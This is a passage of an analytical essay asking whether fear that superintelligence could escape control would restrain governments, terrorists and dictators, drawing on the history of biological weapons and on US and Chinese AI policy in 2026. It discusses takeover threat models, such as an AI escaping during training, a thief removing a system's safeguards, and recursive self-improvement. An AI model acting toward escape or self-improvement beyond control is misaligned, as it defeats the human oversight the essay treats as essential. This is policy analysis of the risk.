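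Nobody has shown that Nixon knew about the trials. Michael Guhin, who prepared the papers for his decision, thought Nixon might have received a summary but had decided on broader grounds. Meselson doubted that Nixon would have paid much attention to test results. He thought it more likely that Nixon expected biological weapons to make the world less manageable and American security less predictable. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

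This evidence suggests that the fear of uncontrollable effects was sincere among at least some officials but exaggerated in public. Nixon's advisers told him privately that control was uncertain, but they justified the decision largely by the weapons' lack of military value. His public statement made uncertain control the main reason. Whether such a fear deters a state depends more on whether its officials sincerely hold it than on whether it is accurate.

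Fear that disease would spread had already delayed the trials once. During John F. Kennedy's presidency, scientific advisers opposed tests in the Pacific because wind or birds might carry disease to South America. The army answered this objection with research suggesting that birds would not carry a dangerous infection that far, and the White House eventually let the tests go ahead.

### Why giving them up was easy

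Three comparisons help to separate the fear of uncontrollable effects from Nixon's other motives.

Nixon kept chemical weapons, even though they also depend on the wind. The Joint Chiefs, Laird and DuBridge all thought that these weapons deterred a Soviet chemical attack. Laird supported giving up biological weapons partly to protect the chemical programme. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, he complained to the National Security Council that people who opposed biological warfare also turned against chemical warfare, and he had been trying since the summer to stop officials using a single term for both. Nixon's formal order, the council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), abolished the combined term.

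Fear of an epidemic cannot explain why Nixon renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce, because toxins cannot multiply or cause an epidemic. His November statement had left their status unclear. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, and Laird wanted to allow those that chemists could make without using living organisms, but Nixon renounced them all in February 1970. Meselson had sent Kissinger a paper that quoted a newspaper editorial asking how the president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. (Nixon had in fact renounced only the first use of nerve gas.) According to Meselson, Kissinger told him afterwards that the paper's section on the president's authority and credibility was the only part that mattered to Nixon, so concern for his reputation can explain the decision.

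Nuclear weapons could also do uncontrollable harm, but no American president has given them up. They made biological weapons unnecessary, because the United States could respond to a biological attack with a nuclear one.

The renunciation was also politically attractive. Tucker suggests that Nixon wanted to deflect criticism of the Vietnam War. Wampler notes that the day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it. DuBridge had already recommended extensive publicity to overcome public distrust.

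In the simple model of the AI race described earlier, the less a state would gain from a weapon, the smaller the risk of disaster needed to make abstaining the better choice, at least if its rival abstains too. Biological weapons added almost nothing to a nuclear arsenal, so a modest fear of disaster could have been enough to stop a nuclear-armed state from building them. For example, if a disaster would have been 999 times as bad as the weapons were useful, a 0.1% risk would have justified giving them up.

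The low military value of biological weapons also explains why Nixon could give them up unilaterally. The United States lost little by abstaining, even if the Soviet Union kept its weapons. Nixon's decision shows that a great power can restrain itself without waiting for a treaty, as Tegmark hopes the United States and China will do with AI. But Nixon's own generals had made little effort to keep the weapons he gave up.

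### A treaty without inspections

Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons in July 1969. The proposal provided for investigations of suspected violations but not for routine inspections, and their absence would normally have troubled the Americans. At the October meeting, William Cargo of the State Department said that verification mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway. His colleague Richard Pedersen added that the United States could then support a treaty for whatever benefits it brought.

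The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and the United States, the Soviet Union and more than 100 other countries signed it. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Meselson points out that it does not forbid building factories that could make such weapons later. The treaty also has no routine inspections, and in 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have strengthened checks on compliance.

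The United States did not give up quite all of its biological weapons either. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that officials at the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small secret stock of germs and toxins in violation of Nixon's orders.

### The Soviet Union goes on building

The Soviet programme dated from 1928 and eventually grew far larger than any other. Meselson told PBS that Moscow, in a 1992 declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention, said it had known in 1969 that the Americans were well ahead. Around the time the United States stopped its programme, the Soviet government decided to prepare to make biological weapons on demand, and it built large standby factories for agents such as anthrax.

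Meselson offered three possible explanations but stressed that he did not know what Soviet leaders had thought. They may have seen the renunciation as a trick by a country that had finished testing its weapons and wanted to keep its rival behind. Or they may have believed Nixon but wanted to make up for weaknesses elsewhere in their forces. The third explanation, which appealed to Meselson, was that a small part of the government kept the programme going without much scrutiny from above, as had happened in the United States for 15 years.

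Wampler suggests that suspicion was at least part of the answer. Soviet officials had reason to doubt both the American promise and the explanation for it. In 1964 a retired general who had led the American programme said publicly that biological weapons could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. The United States also continued classified defensive research, which could include some work on offensive methods, and the CIA's stock was later revealed.

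If Nixon did intend to persuade other countries that the weapons were useless, the Soviet Union was the least likely to believe him, because it had its own experts and its spies probably knew about the American trials. The message may have been more persuasive to countries that knew less. Ed Regis, whose history of the American programme Tucker was reviewing, called Nixon's decision one of the grandest failures in recent political history because the Soviet Union and others cheated. Tucker thought this too harsh and believed that many more states would have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. Meselson agrees, but there is no way to test this claim.

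The Soviet programme also went further than the American one in developing contagious weapons. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said it had developed smallpox and plague as weapons. Both can spread from person to person. By his account, Soviet planners intended them mainly for distant targets such as American cities, rather than for battlefields where their own troops would be fighting. An epidemic could still have spread back to the Soviet Union, but leaders planning for total war may have regarded that as a secondary problem. They also had a smallpox vaccine.

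Alibek's account makes it hard to argue that fear of contagion alone will keep a government from building a weapon. It does not show that Soviet leaders would have been willing to use one, because they could store the weapons, plan for a war they hoped would never come, and put off deciding how much risk to accept.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk. At least 66 people died, and some estimates reach 300, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. The authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge that the military was responsible until 1992.

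The accident did not end the programme. Alibek said the military moved anthrax production to a remote site in Kazakhstan, and work continued through the 1980s. Secrecy helped the government avoid pressure from its own people, and the limited death toll may have made the leak look like a failure of safety procedures at one plant. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so the outbreak ended by itself. A leak of a contagious agent might have done more to discourage the government, but it would have been a much worse disaster.

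### Japan, Germany and Britain

Earlier programmes give little support to the idea that fear of losing control keeps states from building biological weapons. In 1932 Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, set out to make the effects of disease more predictable and controllable so that the army could use disease as a weapon. He persuaded his superiors to set up Unit 731, a secret organisation in occupied Manchuria that killed prisoners in experiments and attacked Chinese towns. Ishii treated poor control as a technical problem and a reason to do more research.

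A Japanese prisoner later told American interrogators that in 1942 Japanese troops had advanced into an area of eastern China that their own side had contaminated with biological weapons. He said he had seen records of more than 1,700 deaths among the troops, mostly from cholera. His testimony is not enough to establish the exact number, but historians generally accept that the attacks harmed Japanese soldiers. Unit 731, which developed the weapons, nevertheless continued its work until the war ended in 1945.

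Germany began research on biological weapons in the early 1930s, but Adolf Hitler showed little enthusiasm and the programme never produced a practical weapon. Tucker does not say why Hitler was unenthusiastic, so this is not good evidence that fear of uncontrollable effects held Germany back.

Britain started its own programme in 1934 because it feared a German attack. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked the United States for 500,000 anthrax bombs so that Britain could retaliate if Hitler used biological weapons. The war ended before the American factory that would make them was ready. As with the atomic bomb, fear of a German programme led Germany's enemies to build more than Germany did.

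None of these countries used biological weapons on a large scale against an enemy that could respond in kind. Regis rejected fear of harming one's own side as a general explanation, because an attacker with bombers or long-range missiles can strike targets far from its own people. Tucker gave more weight to a long-standing moral revulsion at poison and disease. Both explanations are about why governments didn't use the weapons, and neither fear nor revulsion stopped them from building them.

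### How far the comparison with AI goes

| Case | What leaders seem to have believed about control | What they did | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1932–1945 | Research could make the effects controllable | Used the weapons in China and continued after harming their own troops | A determined advocate, and an enemy with no biological weapons |
| Germany, 1930s–1945 | Unclear | Kept research small | Hitler's lack of enthusiasm |
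| Britain, 1934–1945 | Unclear, but any doubts did not stop the programme | Prepared to retaliate with anthrax | Fear of a German attack |
| United States, 1942–1969 | Trials suggested that the effects were fairly predictable | Built an arsenal | Fear of attack, and habit |
| United States, 1969–1970 | Many advisers doubted that they could control the effects | Gave up all biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, fear of cheap weapons spreading, Vietnam, and a wish to protect the chemical programme |
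| Soviet Union, from 1972 | The risks were apparently manageable, even with contagious agents | Expanded a banned programme | Suspicion of the United States, a wish for insurance, and perhaps weak oversight |

Only the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons fits the argument that fear of uncontrollable effects deters states from building a weapon, and the United States had several other reasons for that decision. The Japanese and Soviet cases count more clearly against the argument, because both governments continued their programs after their weapons had killed their own people.

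However, these cases are a poor test of how leaders would respond to an uncontrollable superintelligence. Anthrax and most other agents that states chose for their arsenals are not contagious, so an accident kills only the people exposed to the agent. An escaped superintelligence could keep gaining power. Smallpox is a closer match because it is contagious, but it cannot plan, and a vaccine exists. Leaders who accepted the dangers of biological weapons might still refuse a risk they believed could destroy their own government.

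States can store biological weapons for years, with some risk of a leak like the one at Sverdlovsk, but the builders of a superintelligence might face the main danger before they finish it.

AI offers larger rewards than biological weapons did, which makes states less likely to hold back. Biological weapons offered a nuclear power almost nothing it did not already have, and they earned no money. AI systems bring in billions of dollars before anyone has built superintelligence, and some governments expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power. Nixon could renounce biological weapons because he still had nuclear weapons to deter any country that kept them. A president who gave up superintelligence could not count on nuclear weapons to protect the country if a rival built it and managed to control it.

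## Would rogue states and terrorist groups be put off?

Most terrorist groups and isolated dictatorships (which American officials often call rogue states) want to protect or rule something that an escaped superintelligence could destroy, so even they have a reason to hold back. The exceptions are a few groups and individuals who want mass death, and perhaps some leaders who expect to lose everything anyway. None of these states, groups or individuals can build a superintelligence today, so what they can steal or download matters more for now than what they believe about control.

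### What terrorists want from a weapon

Modern terrorists rely almost entirely on guns and bombs. *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2017) studied more than 350 organisations and found that a group's goals and size affect which weapon it uses. Guns put the attacker at greater risk, so groups with few recruits tend to avoid them. But guns are more precise, and a group that wants to keep order in a territory needs them. Militias and groups with goals that cross national borders did not fit this pattern.

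Terrorists have very rarely used biological weapons. In *Going Viral*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek (2022) cite a database of more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019, only 38 of which involved such weapons. They ask whether COVID-19 would make terrorists more interested in using disease as a weapon. This is similar to the question about AI, because the pandemic showed everyone how much harm something uncontrollable can do.

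They concluded that the difficulty of controlling contagious diseases would discourage most groups from using them. A group that fights for a people or a territory would risk killing its own supporters, and the survivors might turn against it. Such a group would have even less use for an escaped superintelligence, which could threaten its people wherever they lived.

These are expert judgements about what terrorists probably think. A group that cares about a territory may still use some indiscriminate weapons. The Islamic State, for example, governed millions of people and used crude chemical weapons dozens of times. But the effects of those weapons stayed fairly close to the target, so the group could use them against enemy troops without endangering everyone it ruled.

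Control matters less to a group that mainly wants attention. The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001 killed five people but frightened far more. A weapon's reputation for being uncontrollable can make it more useful for spreading fear, as long as the actual damage is limited. Extinction would defeat the group's purpose. As Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) ask in *Existential Terrorism*, "if every human is dead, who would hear the message?" But such a group might threaten to release a dangerous AI, or cause a smaller disaster with one.

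### The few who want humanity to end

Kallenborn and Ackerman use "existential terrorism" to mean violence by non-state groups or individuals that might cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They describe three beliefs that could lead a group to want this. Some apocalyptic movements think a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Some radical environmentalists think nature can recover only without people or without civilisation. An extreme form of utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, could imply that ending all human life would be a kindness, although Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no group that has adopted it.

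Someone who wants humanity to end may see the warning that nobody could stop a superintelligence as a reason to build one. As Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, a terrorist could ignore research on aligning AI and build a system without safeguards.

But most of these people want something to survive. In the 1970s a Chicago group called RISE wanted to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened environmentalists, so it needed a planet that could still support life. A superintelligence that used up every resource it could find might destroy forests and animals along with people. An environmentalist who understood this would have nearly as much reason to fear it as a government would. The danger would attract only someone who wanted everything to end, or who trusted God or fate to save whatever deserved saving.

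Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. Groups that want this are rarer, because their members must share an ideology. Individuals acting alone have so far found it much harder than groups to do great harm.

The number of people with access therefore matters greatly. Suppose that one person in a million would release an uncontrollable AI if given the chance, and that each decides independently. If 1,000 people could release one, the chance that somebody does is about 0.1%. If a million people could, it is 63%, and with ten million it is almost certain. The unilateralist's curse follows the same arithmetic, but here the person who acts may understand the danger perfectly well, so better warnings would not help.

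Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that the danger depends on whether building a superintelligence takes a massive data centre or only a laptop connected to the cloud. They consider existential terrorism by any method extremely unlikely in the near to medium term, mainly because it requires far more skill and resources than terrorists have.

### Al-Qaeda and the enemy's warnings

In 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. One held a message to Atef, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organisation. Zawahiri had been reading about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that, despite their extreme danger, al-Qaeda had become aware of them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern.

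He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to show how small an amount of anthrax could devastate Washington. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest instead to a Japanese cult's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both events could have contributed.

The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri was unhappy with the first scientist he recruited and dismissed him in 2000. The second had to abandon his laboratory when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001.

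Zawahiri listed the weapons' destructive power among their attractions. But al-Qaeda's case is a limited test of self-deterrence because the group concentrated on anthrax, which is not contagious. Its leaders did not have to decide whether to start an epidemic that might reach Muslim countries.

Harmouch (2025) argues in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that American and allied pressure has prevented al-Qaeda from carrying out such an attack on the United States, and that the group's ambition remains as strong as ever. Some of her evidence for the effect of this pressure comes from former CIA officials, who have a reason to credit their agency. Al-Qaeda's tiny budget and trouble with recruits suggest that its own weakness helped too, and neither explanation involves fear of the weapons.

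According to Harmouch, al-Qaeda's de facto leader, Saif al-Adel, wrote in 2023 that only weapons of mass destruction could deter America, Europe and Russia, and that whether to use them would depend on the enemy. A government might reason the same way about its nuclear arsenal. This plan requires a weapon that al-Qaeda could choose whether to use, so an uncontrollable superintelligence would be useless for it.

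On the other hand, al-Qaeda's commentary on COVID-19 dwelt on ruined economies and on armies pinned down by an invisible enemy. *Going Viral* predicted that the pandemic would make most Islamist extremists less interested in contagious weapons, though not those who care little about harming other Muslims. The commentary is a reason to doubt that prediction, but it doesn't refute it, because praising a disaster in propaganda is much easier than choosing to cause one.

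### A cult that expected to survive

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that its leader, Shoko Asahara, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Asahara predicted an apocalypse and taught at first that his followers could help avert it, later that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek links the last change to 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes.

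Aum had advantages that al-Qaeda lacked. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Yet its biological attacks appear to have harmed nobody. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, but fell far short of the apocalypse that Asahara wanted. Bleek draws on the interviews with former cult leaders used in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). He attributes the cult's failures about as much to its bungling as to the difficulty of the task.

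The danger to themselves did not stop members of Aum Shinrikyo, who carried on after accidentally exposing themselves to the biological weapons they had made. The weapons did not work, so the members were unharmed and never learned how they would have reacted to a real accident. After these failures, the group's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, whereas Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda had taken similar warnings as useful advice.

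Aum is the clearest case of a group that wanted a disaster beyond anyone's control, but its members did not expect to die in it. Their prophet had promised that they would survive, so a warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, would probably not have deterred them.

Ordinary members' fears could not have done much to restrain the cult either. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes. According to Bleek, many workers at the weapons plants probably did not know what they were helping to make.

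### Leaders with little left to lose

Governments have more to protect than a cult does, but a leader's interests can differ from the country's. In 1994 the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke analysed "gambling for resurrection", in which a leader who expects to lose office continues a failing war because only an unlikely victory would keep him in power. If the gamble fails, he loses the office he would have lost anyway, and the public suffers most of the additional harm. Argentina's military rulers are often cited as having made a similar gamble when they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, during an economic crisis. They fell from power after Britain recaptured the islands.

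A simple model shows when such a leader would gamble on superintelligence. Suppose that he has a probability s of keeping power if he does not build one, and a probability π of controlling it if he does. Control would secure his rule. Keeping power is worth 1 to him and losing it is worth 0, but a catastrophe is worth −L, because he may also care about his life, his family or his country. Building is better for him if

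π − (1 − π)L > s, or π > (s + L)/(1 + L).

The table gives the chance of control he would need before building.

| His chance of keeping power if he does not build | Catastrophe is no worse than losing power (L = 0) | L = 1 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 52.5% | 90.5% |

A desperate leader who cares only about office will build if he sees more than a 5% chance of control, whereas a secure one needs 95%. The difference nearly disappears when L is 9, because even the desperate leader then has a lot to lose. Desperation is most dangerous in leaders who care little about what happens after they fall. If π is zero, no leader gains by building. This supports Tegmark's argument even for desperate governments, provided they accept that control is impossible, but they also have the strongest motive to believe it is possible.

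Psychology gives a further reason to expect risk-taking. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point and are more willing to take risks to avoid losses than to make gains. In one of their experiments, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average.

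A leader who has nothing more to lose can be rational to gamble for resurrection. Prospect theory predicts that leaders may gamble even when they have more to lose, because they cannot accept a loss that seems certain. But Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose between imaginary sums of money, which is weak evidence of how a dictator would choose when risking his own life.

Leaders who are losing a war do not always take every gamble available. Germany had large stocks of nerve gas in 1945, but Hitler did not use them against the Allied armies even as his regime collapsed. Historians usually cite fear of retaliation and German weakness in the air as reasons. Fear of retaliation is deterrence by punishment, but the case still shows that a doomed regime can hold back.

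### What an autocrat fears

Dictators have their own reason to distrust an AI they cannot control. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds of whom fell to insiders in a coup. Many dictators therefore keep their generals weak and set their security services to watch one another. They can see, without any theory of AI, that a disobedient AI cleverer than everyone else would be a dangerous subordinate.

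The same fear makes an obedient superintelligence more tempting, because a ruler who had one would depend less on generals and informers who might betray him. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might release a superintelligence because he believed it shared his ideology. A dictator who believed this is less likely than most leaders to hear that he is wrong, since his engineers may be afraid to tell him.

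Fear of blowback can also limit what governments give to others. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek think a state sponsor of terrorism would hesitate to provide a contagious weapon, because the disease could spread back across its border.

North Korea's nuclear forces offer some evidence of how an autocrat handles control of powerful weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) reports that the country may be enabling others to launch its weapons, so that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation. The revised constitution also gives explicit command authority to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim's post. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Korean Peninsula Update* describes a structure meant to make nuclear responses automatic and prompt.

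Like the Soviet leaders who built Perimeter, Kim appears willing to give up some control over what happens after his death. But an AI that escaped could threaten him while he was alive and in power, so his nuclear policy is not good evidence that he would accept that risk.

### North Korea, Russia and Iran

North Korea has embraced military AI. Its ruling party's congress in early 2026 emphasised the technology for the first time, and *North Korea’s Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026) reports that every branch of the armed forces, including the one responsible for nuclear missiles, is to modernise with it. The article warns of technical weaknesses and accidental nuclear war. In September, Kim Jong Un spent three days touring munitions plants and called for more AI in weapons (Reddy, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*, 2026). At an exhibition in October,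 he demanded "absolute superiority" in drones (Reddy, *Kim Jong Un calls for ‘absolute superiority’ in drones*, 2026).

These plans are for AI that follows orders. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) explains that they appeal to the regime because it has long looked for tools that do a lot of damage for little money. A cheap drone fits that strategy much better than an enormously expensive project to build AI that might turn against it. Kim's enthusiasm for military AI therefore does not show that he would accept a loss of control.

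In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and that the technology brings threats that are hard to predict. Russia has since helped North Korea, and in October 2026 the two countries' education chiefs agreed to more exchanges on AI (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*).

Iran's leaders have talked mainly about being denied access to AI. In August 2024 Ayatollah Ali Khamenei told the government to master the deeper layers of AI rather than merely use it, and warned that an international agency might one day restrict access. He compared AI with nuclear technology, over which Iran has faced inspections and sanctions for years. A government with that history could easily see foreign warnings about superintelligence as an excuse to hold the country back.

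The three countries have also shown little enthusiasm for international discussion of the risks. In November 2024 a United Nations committee approved a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia voting against and Iran abstaining. The three voted the same way the following year, according to the United Nations, when the General Assembly approved informal talks in Geneva on the subject by 167 votes to 5. But the United States also voted against the talks, after supporting a similar resolution in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Opposition to the talks is therefore poor evidence that a government is unusually reckless, and the votes concerned military AI rather than superintelligence.

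North Korea and Russia may have less reason to gamble than their reputations suggest. Both have nuclear weapons, which make invading them very dangerous, so their leaders can probably survive without superintelligence, and their s in the model above is fairly high. Their s would fall if they came to believe that an American or Chinese superintelligence could disable their arsenals. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, so its leaders may feel less secure. Iran is also much further from being able to build a superintelligence than the United States or China.

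### Does belief matter if they cannot build it?

Sanctions, chip shortages and the cost of data centres keep all these actors well behind the frontier. While they remain behind, it matters little whether Kim or an apocalyptic cult believes that superintelligence can be controlled. Their lag also weakens one excuse for racing, because North Korea would not take the lead if the United States and China both stopped. Formal models suggest that laggards are the hardest to restrain through fear, but they assume that the laggard still has some chance of winning.

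Copying a model is much cheaper than training one. When the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released its R1 model in early 2025, NK News' *How North Korea could leverage China’s DeepSeek AI model* argued that North Korea could build its own system on it. The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* describes a report by Anthropic that North Korean operatives have used a commercial American model to create fake identities. The article also cites a UN estimate that North Korean hackers have stolen about $3 billion in cryptocurrency since 2017, much of which paid for nuclear weapons and missiles.

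Terrorists have begun to use AI too. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, and reported in July 2026 that the group had used AI to help plan attacks. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian wrote the same month that terrorists rarely pioneer technologies but are often good at adopting them.

These are all cases of misuse, in which an AI does what a malicious person wants. The difficulty of controlling a superintelligence gives a hacker no reason to avoid a chatbot that obeys him. Better control would make a stolen model more useful to the thief, unless it also prevented him from giving the model orders. So the argument against racing could be correct and still do nothing to prevent this kind of harm.

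Theft could also lead to a real loss of control. Suppose a laboratory has a system close to superintelligence, limits what it can do, and keeps people ready to switch it off. A thief who copied the system could remove the limits or set it to work on improving itself. He would still need chips to run it, but he would avoid most of the cost of developing it. What he did with it would depend heavily on his beliefs about control. A spy who wanted a weapon for his government would have a selfish reason to keep the restrictions that made it safe, while a follower of someone like Asahara might remove them on purpose.

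An insider would not have to steal the system. Kallenborn and Ackerman worry about a radicalised computer scientist who already has access to the data centre. In a similar case in biology, the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, who studied the disease for the American government.

Terrorists could also contribute to a loss of control without using AI themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe one scenario in which a government responds to an attack by sending a superintelligence to hunt down the group responsible, and in its haste removes the safeguards. The government would have taken the risk, though the terrorists might have wanted only attention.

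## Do leaders in Washington and Beijing believe AI could escape control, and has it slowed them?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most advanced AI, so their governments' beliefs about control matter far more than North Korea's. Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. Donald Trump dismissed the warnings for months, then said in November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". But by early December neither government had limited how powerful an AI its own companies could build or how fast they could build it. The official measure most likely to slow anyone was an American chip restriction aimed at China.

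### How much a statement proves

A leader who fears losing control of AI will probably call for human control, but so will many leaders who don't, because saying so doesn't require them to give anything up. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a leader seriously fears losing control. The table shows how far different actions should move that estimate. The percentages in the two middle columns are illustrative guesses.

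| What the leader does | Chance of this if the leader fears losing control | Chance if not | Observer's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for human control of AI | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| Agrees to regular talks about the risks | 80% | 40% | 46% |
| Halts the country's own most advanced projects | 40% | 2% | 90% |
| Lets those projects continue | 60% | 98% | 21% |

Halting AI projects is strong evidence that leaders fear losing control of AI, because it requires a large sacrifice. Letting the projects continue is weaker evidence that they are unafraid, since a frightened leader who expects the rival to carry on may see nothing to gain by stopping, as in the RAND model. Governments that race may therefore be more worried than they appear.

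### Washington's policy of winning

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That July the White House published its main AI plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan did recommend research on making AI easier to understand and control, partly because the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. The administration thus accepted that control was imperfect, but treated this as an engineering problem to solve during the race.

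In September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies asked their industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump told journalists in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He said that instead of guardrails, the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). He also complained of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026).

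The slogan about winning is about the size of the prize, not how likely Trump thinks the winner is to lose control. Someone who put that chance at 20% but was sure that China would build advanced AI anyway could use the same slogan. The talk of a conspiracy is better evidence of his view, because it suggests that he did not take the warnings seriously at the time.

Trump's vocabulary makes his beliefs harder to read. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the White House said in September that China had agreed to use the term too, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry as attaching importance to the change, but Chinese official accounts in English still write "AI". So when Trump says that he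 and Xi discussed superintelligence, he may mean the AI that already exists. After their talks in November, he said that they both had a strong interest in the subject but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Trump's tone changed a little that month. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that superintelligence "may be too super". The remark is too short to show whether he meant that AI might escape control, help criminals or take people's jobs. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails".

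A day earlier, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. He argued that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This is compatible with the guardrails, because a president can make a deal with one rival and still refuse rules that bind everyone. His position on 29 September is harder to reconcile with them. He did not want to work with Xi on governing AI at all then, because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Either he changed his mind in under two months, or he considers the guardrails too modest to hurt those companies.

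### What Congress would limit

Serious concern is easier to find in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer (December 2026), describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further.

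| Proposal | Who is behind it | How it would treat developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |
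| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Outlaws superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pauses advanced development |

Requiring approval before release would do a lot to prevent misuse but less to prevent loss of control, because a system could escape while its developers were still training or testing it. Tegmark's proposed standards cover development as well as deployment for this reason. Only the SAFE AI Act and the outright ban would clearly cover development too. Casar has since suggested a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He called this ban a priority for the next Congress, according to a November article in the magazine Reason.

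None of these proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, which improves the chances of strong legislation, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, so even if the new Congress passed the act in its first month, they would not begin until the middle of 2028. The bills are good evidence that some American lawmakers believe AI could escape control, but they have not yet slowed any projects.

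### Beijing's plans for an AI that breaks loose

China's government has written about loss of control in more detail than Trump's has. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a safety framework of September 2024, which the country's internet regulator oversaw. The framework said nobody could rule out that a future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control a governing principle, which an expert commentary on the regulator's website connected to threats to human survival. The second version also said that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come before an AI acted in these ways. Katzke and Futerman tie the danger to the same kind of leap.

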